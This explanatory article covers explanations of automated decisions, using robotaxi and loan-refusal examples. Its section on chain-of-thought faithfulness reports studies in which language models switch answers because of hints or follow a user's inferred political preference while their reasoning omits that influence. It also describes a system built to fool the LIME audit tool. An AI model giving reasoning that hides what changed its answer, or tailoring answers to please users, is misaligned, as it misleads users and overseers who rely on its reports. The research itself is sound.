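# Accurate, sufficient and useful explanations of automated decisions, and what transparency standards require

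## Automated decisions, their explanations and the people who receive them

An automated decision is an output or action that a system produces without a person deciding the individual case. Examples include a bank's scoring of loan applications, a driverless taxi's steering and braking, and the answers of a language model (a program that generates text). An explanation is information that people receive as a reason, or part of a reason, for such a decision. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) use nearly the same definition in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, and they count speech and pictures as well as text. The research field that develops explanations is called explainable AI, but the need for them is older than that name. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had an explanation component.

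In the first of two invented cases, a driverless taxi with one passenger is going down a two-lane street at night. It brakes and stops in the middle of its lane, and a voice in the cabin says, "Stopping for an object on the road." The passenger looks through the windscreen and sees only steam rising from a manhole cover. Behind the taxi, a delivery driver starts to honk.

In the other case, a woman applies online for a loan to buy a used van. She earns $40,000 a year and, according to the bank's file, owes $32,000. A scoring system turns her down within seconds, and no bank employee reads the application. Her rejection letter gives one reason: "Your existing debts are too high for your income."

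In 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the city of Wuhan, according to the Associated Press report *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. One passenger's screen read "Driving system malfunction. Staff are expected to arrive in 5 minutes." Nobody came, so the passenger pressed an SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, and eventually got out alone. Others were afraid to leave their seats because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The message gave a cause that was probably true, but it didn't include what passengers needed to know, which was whether to stay in the car.

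### Who asks why

Passengers and applicants are not the only people who may want a reason.

| Case | Who asks | What they want to do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Passenger | Decide whether to stay seated, get out or call for help |
| Taxi | Bystander, such as the driver behind | Decide whether to wait, go round or phone someone |
| Taxi | Remote operator, who supports the car from a control centre | Decide whether the car can safely go on, and by which path |
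| Taxi | Engineer | Find the fault and repair it |
| Taxi | Certifier, who approves vehicles for the road | Judge whether the software is safe in all the conditions it will meet |
| Taxi | Accident investigator | Reconstruct the sequence of events and find the causes |
| Taxi | Court | Decide who is liable |
| Loan | Applicant | Get a loan next time, or challenge this refusal |
| Loan | Bank employee | Answer the applicant's questions and catch mistaken refusals |
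| Loan | Regulator | Check whether the bank treats applicants lawfully as a group |

These people differ in what they know and in how much time they have, from a few seconds for the passenger to perhaps years for a court. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a research seminar, compare a driver, who knows how to operate a car, with a mechanic, who knows how it works inside. The taxi passenger needs something like the driver's knowledge, and the engineer needs something like the mechanic's. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, say the field has long failed to agree on what "explainable" means because several communities ask an AI system "Why?" and mean different things by the question.

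Bystanders are the easiest to forget because they have no screen, no app and no contract with the company. A woman who spent 50 minutes at an intersection behind two taxis from the American company Waymo called the police, Motor1 reported in *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*. More people will end up in that position. By August 2026, Waymo was putting cars into 15 US cities, and the cars kept running into situations for which they had no set response, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

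Omeiza and colleagues describe the "Molly problem", posed by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. An empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, and no one sees it happen. Investigators would have to work out the cause largely from what the car detected and which road rules and signs it acted on.

One recipient can need different information for different purposes. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) separates recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contesting, which aims to overturn a past one. Suppose that $8,000 of the van buyer's recorded debt is a loan she repaid last year. The letter doesn't tell her how far her debts must fall, which she needs to know for recourse. It also omits the $32,000 debt figure in the bank's file, which she needs in order to contest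 the decision, because on Huang and Grote's account she is the one who has to spot the error.

Companies also have their own reasons for explaining decisions. Martens and colleagues list five reasons for giving explanations: to make people more willing to adopt a system, to justify individual decisions, to reveal faulty reasoning, to improve the model, and to help everyone involved learn over time. An explanation can serve the first purpose very well for the bank while leaving the applicant no better off.

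### How a learned model reaches an output

A learned model is a formula with adjustable numbers. Engineers collect past cases with known outcomes, such as old loans and whether the borrowers repaid, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the formula's outputs match those outcomes as closely as it can. The adjusted formula is then used to calculate outputs for new cases.

Sometimes anyone with a little training can read the formula. Logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1. Imagine that the bank's model has just two inputs, both in thousands of dollars:

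z = 1 + 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debts

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The bank approves applications with a score of 0.5 or more, which is the same as z being zero or more. For the van buyer, z = 1 + 2 − 3.2 = −0.2, which gives a score of about 0.45, so the bank refuses. If the repaid loan were removed from her file, z would be 0.6 and the bank would approve her application. The one-line calculation of z contains every reason for the refusal. Financial institutions often prefer simple models because their staff can work with them, according to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026).

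A neural network also multiplies and adds, but in many layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Debts no longer have a single weight, because their effect on the score depends on income, payment history and every other input, through a huge quantity of numbers that nobody chose or labelled. Engineers can inspect every number and still not have a reason that a person could follow, which is why people call such models black boxes. *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) borrows the scholar Jenna Burrell's term for this problem, a "mismatch" between optimisation in very many dimensions and human-scale reasoning.

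Driving software has been moving from separate components to a single network. In the older design, one component detects objects, another predicts how they will move and a third plans the path, so an engineer can look at what passes between them. If the taxi with the steam works this way, its records may show an object in the lane ahead. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, study the newer "end-to-end" models, in which one network takes in camera pictures, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". The models they examine score possible paths on avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable surface, obeying traffic lights and making progress, and use the scores to choose a path. These models lack the clear interfaces between components that the older design had. A single neuron (one unit of the network) often responds to several unrelated features, so there may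 be no part of the network that represents only "object in the lane".

The internal signals of driving models are hard to interpret, but it can be done. Motzkus and Bernhard broke these signals into more meaningful concepts, suppressed some that they had linked to errors, and measured an improvement in driving, including collision avoidance. This work requires engineers with access to the whole model, so it would not help the passenger on the night.

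*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a disagreement over whether black-box models are necessary. Some researchers hold that readable models make less accurate predictions. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that in many cases they are just as accurate, and that for high-stakes decisions, anyone who wants to use a black box should have to justify it.

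### Four kinds of explanation

The two-input loan model is small enough to show the common kinds of explanation side by side.

A *feature attribution* scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Suppose the average applicant earns $50,000 and owes $20,000, which gives z = 1.5. The van buyer's total is 1.7 lower, with her debts accounting for 1.2 of the gap and her income for 0.5. Nobody can do this subtraction directly with a black box, so engineers use tools that estimate the contributions from outside. Phillips and colleagues describe two popular ones, LIME and SHAP. LIME queries the model on inputs close to the real one and fits a simple, readable model to the outputs. SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, with the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. For pictures, the result is usually a saliency map, which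 highlights the pixels that contributed most. A saliency map of the taxi's camera view might highlight the patch of steam. As Motzkus and Bernhard object, it would show where in the image the important information lay, but not what the model had taken it to be.

A *rule* states conditions that are sufficient for the decision. The loan model refuses anyone with an income of $40,000 or less and debts above $30,000. The van buyer meets both conditions, so the model refuses her.

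A *counterfactual explanation* states what change in the input would have led to a different decision. Suppose a bank would have approved a rejected applicant's loan if she had owed $2,000 less, or if she had earned $4,000 more. Both explanations are true, and someone has to choose which to put in the letter. The choice can be innocent, as in Górski's example of an applicant who can cancel a credit card but cannot become younger, so only the advice about the card is useful. It can also be dishonest. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman about her income, job tenure and loan amount but withholds the counterfactual that she would have got the loan if she were a man.

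A *natural-language reason* is a sentence like the one in the bank's letter or the taxi's announcement. It may put one of the other kinds into words, or it may come from a different source. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a taxi in which one trained program drives and a separate language model decides when the passenger should get an explanation. The language model works from the passenger's request, a short description of the manoeuvre and a summary of the surroundings, such as the speed limit and the colour of the next traffic light. None of this comes from inside the driving program. Omeiza and colleagues raise a related concern about methods that learn to explain driving from annotated video. Most of the datasets show the street but not the vehicle's internal state, so it is doubtful how closely the resulting sentences track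 what the vehicle's software did. When a language model makes the decision itself, the natural-language reason is often its chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before answering.

### One decision or the whole system

All four examples above concern one refusal, so researchers call them *local* explanations. A *global* explanation describes how the system behaves in general. In the loan model, the weight of −0.10 on debts is global because it applies to every applicant, while the 1.2 that debts took off the van buyer's total is local. Omeiza and colleagues apply the terms to vehicles, where a global explanation covers the car's entire behaviour and a local one covers part of it.

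Who needs which kind of explanation follows fairly directly from the purposes in the table. The passenger, the applicant and the accident investigator start from one event, while the certifier and the regulator care about the pattern across many decisions. They may never see that pattern in individual letters, even if each letter is correct. For example, a bank can cite debts and income in every refusal while turning down one neighbourhood far more often than another. Some people need both kinds at different times. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-assessment system when starting to use it, and later wants the reasoning about a particular patient.

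### What produced the decision, and whether it was right

Suppose the taxi company answers the passenger's complaint by pointing out that a careful driver stops whenever there might be something on the road. This is a justification because it gives grounds for thinking that the stop was right, and it would sound just as good if the real cause had been a crashed computer. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) says that a justification shows why a decision is good and need not describe how the decision was actually made. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) similarly distinguishes explanation, which covers how a decision arose, from justification, which covers the reasons that make it acceptable.

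Writers use "explanation" and "justification" in different ways, which causes confusion. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which deals with reason-giving in law, treats explanation as one part of justification. Huang and Grote reserve "justification" for the question of whether anyone should use the model at all, for the whole population it is applied to. The AI researcher Peter Clark, in a talk that Stumpf and colleagues summarise, uses "explanation" for an argument that a conclusion is valid, whether or not the argument reflects what the model did. Most of the other writers would call that a justification. Górski thinks that borrowers need a legal justification as well as a technical explanation, and that the law should give them both. That may well be right, but a justification is different from an explanation and needs its own name, because anyone can write a decent justification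 afterwards without knowing what happened inside the system.

Martens and colleagues add that applicants are especially likely to confuse "Why did the system deny me credit?", which is about the model, with "Why am I not credit-worthy?", which is about their finances. A model can predict well from proxies that don't cause the outcome it predicts, so a correct answer to the first question may not answer the second.

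Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from decision accuracy, which is whether the decision was right. If the taxi's software did register the steam as an object, the announcement correctly reported the cause of a mistaken stop.

That leaves three properties of explanations to compare. An explanation is accurate to the degree that it correctly reports what produced the decision. It is sufficient if it contains enough either to account for the decision or to serve the recipient's purpose. It is useful if it helps the recipient do what they need it for.

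Phillips and colleagues hold that an explanation must be accurate to be useful, but warn that a detailed, accurate explanation can be less useful to some audiences than a short one. In a lending example from Martens and colleagues, a rejected applicant receives a list of the 100 most important features, when an extra $200 of income would have been enough to get the loan. Every entry on that list could be correct. This raises the question of whether an accurate and sufficient explanation is necessarily useful to the person who receives it.

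## What it means for an explanation to be accurate

Suppose that on another trip, a woman on foot steps into the driverless taxi's lane. The taxi brakes in time, and the voice in the cabin says, "Stopping for a cyclist." The passenger can see that there is no bicycle. The perception software had misread the woman as a cyclist, the planning software received the entry "cyclist, in lane" and ordered a stop, and the announcement repeated that entry.

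The announcement is accurate as an explanation, because an entry for a cyclist did produce the stop. Most passengers would still call it wrong, because it misdescribes the street. The stop was also the right decision, since a careful driver would have stopped for the woman too. The report of what the system did, the system's picture of the world, and the decision therefore need to be checked separately, because any of them can be right while the others are wrong.

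| What happens | Report of what the system did | Picture of the street | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software takes a pedestrian for a cyclist and stops; the voice announces a cyclist | True | False | Right |
| The same, but someone has changed the announcement to "pedestrian" | False | False | Right |
| The software correctly detects a cyclist riding away on the pavement and brakes hard in fast traffic; the voice announces a cyclist | True | True | Wrong |
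| A computer crash stops the taxi just as a correctly detected cyclist crosses ahead; the voice announces a cyclist | False | True | Right |

Changing the announcement to "pedestrian" would please the passenger but make the explanation less accurate. It would also hide an important fault. Cyclists usually move faster than people on foot, so software that has mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist might predict that she will clear the lane sooner than she does, and start the vehicle again too early.

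The van buyer's letter is also accurate, but the refusal it explains was wrong because of the repaid loan in her file. Making the letter more accurate wouldn't correct the refusal.

### Measuring accuracy

Researchers test explanations of large neural networks indirectly, because nobody can check them by reading the network's formula. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of tests. Perturbation tests change the input and record the effect on the output. Localization tests compare the explanation with a cause whose position the researchers already know, usually because they planted it.

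In a simplified example of a perturbation test, a network scores pictures for the presence of a cyclist, and one picture is divided into four patches: front wheel, rear wheel, rider and road. A blank picture scores 0.10. The score rises by 0.60 if at least one wheel is visible and by another 0.20 if the rider is visible, so the full picture scores 0.90. Two attribution methods rank the patches by importance. Method A ranks them front wheel, rear wheel, rider, road, and Method B ranks them front wheel, rider, rear wheel, road.

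In a deletion test, the researcher blanks out the patches one by one, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the score each time. If the ranking is good, the score drops sharply early on, so a low average is better. In an insertion test, the researcher starts with a blank picture and adds the patches in the same order, and a high average is better.

| Test | Method | Start | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | Average |
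|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Deletion | B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Insertion | A | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Insertion | B | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

With the same network and the same picture, method A does better on deletion and method B does better on insertion, because either wheel can substitute for the other. After the front wheel is deleted, most of the score depends on the rear wheel, so deletion favors the method that ranks the rear wheel second. In the insertion test, the rear wheel adds nothing once the front wheel is in place, so insertion favors the method that ranks the rider second. A patch's importance depends on which other patches are present, and a single ranking can't show that.

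To delete part of an image, a researcher can paint a patch grey or black, or blur it, and Baer and colleagues list sensitivity to this choice among the known limitations of perturbation tests. If a network was trained on ordinary street scenes, none of its training images contained a grey square, so its score may fall because of the square itself rather than the loss of what it covers. Phillips and colleagues describe a variant in which researchers remove the important pixels, retrain the system and measure how much worse its decisions get. Retraining adapts the network to the gaps, but it also produces a different network from the one the explanation was meant to describe.

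Localization tests usually need synthetic data. Suppose a researcher generates signals of 100 time points and plants a bump at points 41 to 60 in every signal of class A. A network learns to recognise class A, and an attribution method highlights points 46 to 65. Of the 20 highlighted points, 15 lie inside the bump, so precision is 75%. The highlight covers 15 of the bump's 20 points, so recall is also 75%. Intersection over union, a common combined measure, divides the 15 shared points by the 25 points in either the bump or the highlight, which gives 60%. A method that highlighted points 31 to 70 would have 100% recall but 50% precision, so even overlap measures can rank two methods differently.

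All these percentages depend on the assumption that the network uses the bump. Suppose the researcher's program also left a faint dip at points 1 to 5 in every class A signal, and the network learned to use the dip rather than the bump. It would still classify every signal correctly. An explanation that highlighted the dip would be right about the network but score 0% on overlap. It would do very well on a deletion test, because flattening those five points would make the network's score for class A collapse. Baer and colleagues use overlap in their experiment on whether more correct explanations improve people's understanding, and they acknowledge that high accuracy on synthetic data doesn't guarantee that a model relies on the intended features. When the two tests conflict in this way, deletion is the better guide, because overlap measures agreement with what the researcher meant the network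 to learn.

### Problems with feature attributions

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues popularised a simpler test for saliency maps, known as a sanity check. Phillips and colleagues describe it as measuring how much the maps change relative to how much the trained models differ. Scrambling a network's numbers erases everything it learned, so a map that looks much the same afterwards can't have reflected that learning and may just show the outlines of objects in the picture. Some popular methods failed even this minimal test. Other researchers found that small changes to a picture could greatly change which pixels a map marked as relevant.

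A company can also make an explanation inaccurate on purpose. The made-up inputs that LIME uses to query a model tend to look slightly artificial. Slack and colleagues, as summarised by Phillips and colleagues, built a system that recognised such inputs and applied a different rule to them than to real cases. A bank could use this method to reject applicants because they live in a particular neighbourhood, while LIME's explanations pointed only to debts and income.

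Even methods that aren't designed to mislead often give different results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four benchmarks. The median rank correlation between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable was below 0.5, where 1 means that two methods rank the features in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

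Two methods can disagree and both be accurate, because they may make different comparisons. Compared with the average applicant, the van buyer loses 1.2 points for her debts and 0.5 for her income. Compared with someone who has no income and no debts, she loses 3.2 points for her debts and gains 2.0 for her income. If people with her income typically owe $16,000, she loses 1.6 points for her debts compared with them. All three calculations are correct and use the same formula, yet her income is a reason for the refusal in the first and a point in her favour in the second.

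Researchers call the point of comparison a baseline. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which concerns flood detection from radar images, explains that the choice of baseline can strongly affect the result even within a single method. *GRANITE* (2026) has a toy example like the one about people who earn the same. The model simply multiplies one feature by a constant, yet that feature's score gains an extra component if the method accounts for its correlation with another feature.

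*Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and are precise enough before reporting a real disagreement between them. It also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all of a short list of intuitive properties. An attribution score given without its baseline is too incomplete a claim for the person who receives it, or anyone else, to judge its accuracy. Agreement between methods is only weak evidence of accuracy, because methods that agree closely can all be wrong, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* warns.

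Different models can also make the same decisions for different reasons. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, examined 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictive behaviour could have substantially different attributions, particularly when one was built from decision trees and the other was linear. Each explanation may be accurate about its own model, so two banks could refuse the same people and give them different but accurate reasons.

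### Whether a language model's reasoning names what changed its answer

A chain of thought reads like a report of how a language model reached its answer. To test whether the report is accurate, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

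The best-known results come from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the study found rates of acknowledging hints as low as 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 models that anyone can download, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The reasoning acknowledged hints based on the user's opinion in 53.9% of cases, but hints based on the model's own earlier answer in only 35.5%. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. The lower figure applies to the many people who read only the answer.

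These rates depend heavily on the marking method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three methods on the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search counted 74.4% of them as faithful, the same search backed by a panel of three language models counted 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 as the only judge counted 69.7%. When the hint was the user's opinion, the panel version gave 97.3% and Claude gave 53.9%. The results differ mainly because a chain of thought can mention a hint in passing without presenting it as a reason for the answer, and Claude was stricter about counting such mentions as faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the panel version and seventh under Claude.

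*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication by an automated research system at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had the same problem. It covers thirty models, including several from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, but could not reproduce the original DeepSeek-R1 numbers. With an older Claude model as the judge, the result was close to the published 39%, while a newer judge rated the same reasoning as far more faithful.

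The more robust finding is that, in all thirty models, the reasoning acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of the gap arose because models sometimes get a question right on a second try without help. After the author removed questions where this happened, the median gap was still 19 points. The problem persists in newer systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints fairly often, and their reasoning rarely mentioned them. For these and other recent models, the judge could see only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left something out. The author is about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

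Hints in exam questions are artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to the daily work of an AI assistant. They asked 15 models for views on matters such as a county-board vote on resettling refugees, and gave them clues to the user's preferences. Each clue was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, and appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool that the model appeared to have called.

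In each of the four conditions, between 43% and 58% of the answers followed the user's preference. All 15 models stated that they were tailoring the answer less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, and less often when the preference arrived through a tool. Depending on the model, the share of cases in which the answer followed the preference without any such statement was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the preference came through a tool than when it came in a message. A user whose assistant reads their email could easily get an answer that suits their politics, with reasoning that sounds impartial.

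Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that many researchers have confused inaccuracy with incompleteness when reasoning omits a hint. Any short text has to leave out most of a huge calculation. They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and tried other tests on them. One of these replaces the whole chain with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning was contributing to it even though it never mentioned the hint. For some models, more than half of the chains that had failed the hint test passed one of the others.

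They also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the hint was close to 90% for one small model, but below 50% for two others. With hints hidden in metadata or marked by black squares, extra attempts made little difference. So incompleteness seems to explain only some of the failures. Even in those cases, a person who gets one explanation doesn't know that another attempt would have mentioned the hint. A chain of thought that gives other reasons but omits the one that changed the answer may contain no false sentence, but it will mislead most readers about why the model answered as it did.

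Reasoning can also include steps that make no difference to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares reasoning with and without a suggested answer in 100 examples, and counts the steps that affected the outcome. Adding the suggestion sharply reduced that count, even in the 37 examples where the model would have given the suggested answer anyway. The answer then depends less on the later steps, though they may still read like an argument.

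Another approach is to treat an explanation as a prediction. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated why Google's Gemma-3-27B claimed that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns 2 to 11. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" had misled the model. If so, neutral names should prevent the error. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with the original names and in 1 of 30 with the names "a" and "b".

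This is a good test because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the reasoning, but it checks a claim about behaviour and doesn't reveal the model's internal calculation. Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether three tools that read a model's internal signals could help another AI system predict the effect of such edits. None of them improved on reading the conversation alone. The tools often picked up both the cause and the effect but almost never the link between them.

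A bank could run the same kind of test on the van buyer's letter by lowering the debts in her file and scoring the application again. She can't run the test herself, so she has to trust the letter.

### Accuracy and plausibility

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is accurate. "Stopping for a cyclist" was accurate but implausible, while "Stopping for a pedestrian" would have been plausible but inaccurate. Plausibility is far easier to measure than accuracy, because researchers can ask people for ratings or check how well a saliency map matches the region an expert has marked. Jin and colleagues (2023) report in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* that a review found 181 papers that proposed an explanation method and tested it quantitatively, and that 68 of them used plausibility, more than used any other criterion.

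Jin and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using agreement with human reasoning to evaluate or optimise explanation methods. They argue that human reasons are the wrong standard. A doctor and a neural network reach a diagnosis in different ways, so an explanation map that matches the doctor's reasoning may not match the network's. If developers tune a method until its maps look like a doctor's, the maps may have nothing to do with the network. Human reasons are also an unreliable guide to human decisions. Phillips and colleagues cite experiments on "choice blindness", in which people gave reasons for selections they had never made.

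Jin and colleagues' more serious worry is that plausible explanations persuade people regardless of whether the decision is right. They reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded 25 brain tumours from scans, saw an AI system's grade with a map, and then made a final decision. The surgeons rated from 0 to 10 how closely the map matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 when the final decision matched the AI's grade and 3.82 when it didn't. This is only indirect evidence, as they admit, because a surgeon whose decision matched the AI's grade may have reached it independently.

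Jin and colleagues prove that if the plausibility of an AI's explanations is independent of whether its outputs are correct, a person working with the AI can't do better than both the person and the AI alone. Suppose a doctor alone grades 80% of tumours correctly and the AI grades 90% correctly. If the explanations are equally convincing for the AI's right and wrong grades, the doctor might accept 70% of each and use her own judgement for the rest. Together they get 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87% correct. This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed 90%, however often she accepts the AI's grades.

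Now suppose that wrong grades come with less convincing explanations, so that she accepts 95% of the right grades and only 30% of the wrong ones. The right grades that she accepts make up 85.5% of all cases. She decides another 11.5% herself and gets 80% of those right, so almost 95% of the final grades are right. But in an earlier study of two medical imaging tasks, the team found no statistical difference in plausibility between explanations of right and wrong predictions. And when they compared 16 explanation methods on brain scans, the methods with the most plausible maps also most often gave convincing maps for wrong predictions.

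The best reply is that people need plausibility to catch mistakes. The passenger who hears "cyclist" but sees a pedestrian can tell from the implausible explanation that the taxi misread the street. A doctor who sees a map that highlights the edge of the scan instead of the tumour has good reason to ignore the AI's grade. Jin and colleagues accept much of this. They would keep plausibility as a signal that helps people verify decisions or detect bias, and they grant that training a *network* for plausibility can make it learn better features. They object to rewarding an explanation method for being convincing, because that removes the warning without correcting the mistake.

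Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "plausibility" means. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists it beside faithfulness and utility as complementary qualities, but uses it to mean that an explanation appears coherent and understandable. Plausibility in that sense is hard to object to, and an explanation can be clear even when the reason it gives is strange. Jin and colleagues make the same point with a network that recognises a bee in a picture by the flower beside it. Highlighting the flower and labelling it "flower" gives an implausible reason for recognising a bee, but everyone can understand it.

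The argument against rewarding methods for looking convincing seems right to both methodologists and users only if accuracy comes first, and the reply to it depends on the same condition. An odd explanation is a useful warning only if it reflects what the system did. Even then, the warning may be weak. For 16 methods on the brain tumour task, plausibility correlated with the quality of the AI's decision at only about 0.3 to 0.4.

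## What it means for an explanation to be sufficient

The van buyer's letter read, "Your existing debts are too high for your income." Whether that explanation is sufficient depends on what it is meant to do. An explanation is sufficient for the decision if the facts in it guarantee the decision, whatever else is in the file. It is sufficient for the recipient if it contains what they need for their purpose. An explanation can easily meet the first standard without meeting the second.

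### Facts that guarantee the decision

Suppose a system f turns each case x into a decision f(x). A set S of the inputs in x is sufficient if f(x′) = f(x) for every possible case x′ that agrees with x on every input in S. It is a *sufficient reason* if it also contains no smaller sufficient set. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) gives an equivalent definition in logical terms.

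A hypothetical lender approves applications that meet at least two of three conditions: an income of at least $36,000, no missed payments in the past 12 months, and at least two years in the current job. An applicant earns $33,500, missed a payment seven months ago and has had her job for three years. She fails the first two conditions, so the lender refuses her. We can find the sufficient reason by holding some of her facts fixed and letting the others vary.

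| Facts held fixed | Facts free to vary | Possible decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, missed payment, three years in job | None | Refusal |
| Low income, missed payment | Time in job | Refusal |
| Low income, three years in job | Payments | Refusal or approval |
| Missed payment, three years in job | Income | Refusal or approval |
| Any one fact alone | The other two | Refusal or approval |

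Only the first two sets guarantee a refusal. The first includes her time in the job, which makes no difference, so the only sufficient reason is her low income together with her missed payment.

A program can find this pair by starting with all the facts, testing each in turn, and dropping it if the remaining facts still guarantee the decision. It drops her time in the job because refusal is still certain without it. It keeps the missed payment and her income because approval becomes possible if either is removed.

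Deleting inputs one at a time doesn't always find the shortest reason. In an example from *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020), a system judges from three tests whether a woman is pregnant. A positive scan guarantees the verdict, but so do positive results on both of the other tests. A program that dropped the scan first would end up with the longer reason and couldn't shorten it any further. Most methods for neural networks settle for a reason like this, which can't be shortened but may not be the shortest, according to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026). *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites a proof that finding the shortest reason is NP-hard even for decision trees, which means that no known method stays fast as the trees grow. The same paper reports that the problem is harder still for neural networks. On medium-sized and large networks, the method in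 *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) produces smaller guaranteed explanations in less time than an earlier method.

A very short sufficient reason may still mean little to most people. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* also describes a network that classifies an image as the digit 0 whenever three particular pixels are white, regardless of the other pixels. This reason explains nothing about the digit's shape to someone who wants to know why the network classified an image as a 0, but it shows an engineer that the network would do the same with images that look nothing like one.

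Language models can often find a sufficient set of facts, but many add facts that don't matter. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a set of rules that allows or blocks requests by AI agents, such as sending a file to an outside address. The rules use ten inputs with 124,416 possible combinations, so the researchers could compute every sufficient reason exactly. Each model saw a request and the decision but not the rules, and had 30 turns to try altered requests or ask whether a set of facts was sufficient.

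Sufficiency alone is easy to achieve, because an explanation can simply list every fact in the file. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite named a sufficient set of facts in 94% of 120 cases, but only 16% of its answers were free of surplus facts. A one-sentence instruction to remove any fact that the decision didn't depend on raised that share to 43%, and raised Claude Haiku 4.5's from 58% to 75%. A small model trained on 2,000 examples of the deletion method reached 92% on these rules. On rules it had never seen, its answers were still sufficient 94% of the time but free of surplus facts only 48% of the time.

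### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores

Nobody can try every possible text, so researchers who study language models use a rougher test. ERASER is a set of tasks in which models answer questions about a text and highlight the snippets that support the answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores for the snippets:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

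Here x is the full text, r is the set of highlighted snippets, and m is the probability the model assigns to its original answer. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the snippets should lower that probability. The sufficiency score should be *low*, because the probability should stay about the same when the model is given only the snippets.

A model rates the film review "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb and the ending is wonderful" as positive with a probability of 0.90. The probabilities in this example are invented.

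| Highlighted snippets | Snippets removed | Snippets alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the acting is superb" | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| "the acting is superb", "the ending is wonderful" | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.60 | −0.02 |

The praise for the acting alone is enough to support the verdict, so its sufficiency score is good. Its comprehensiveness score is poor because the praise for the ending can replace it, as one wheel could replace the other in the cyclist picture. A person who saw only the praise for the acting would not know that the ending mattered.

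*Lost in Interpretation* (2026) found this combination when models explained, in English, their answers about texts in other languages. It calls the combination a "signature of rhetorically tight summaries" that don't reflect what the model relied on. The paper treats higher sufficiency scores as better, the opposite of ERASER's convention, so anyone comparing results should check which convention each one uses.

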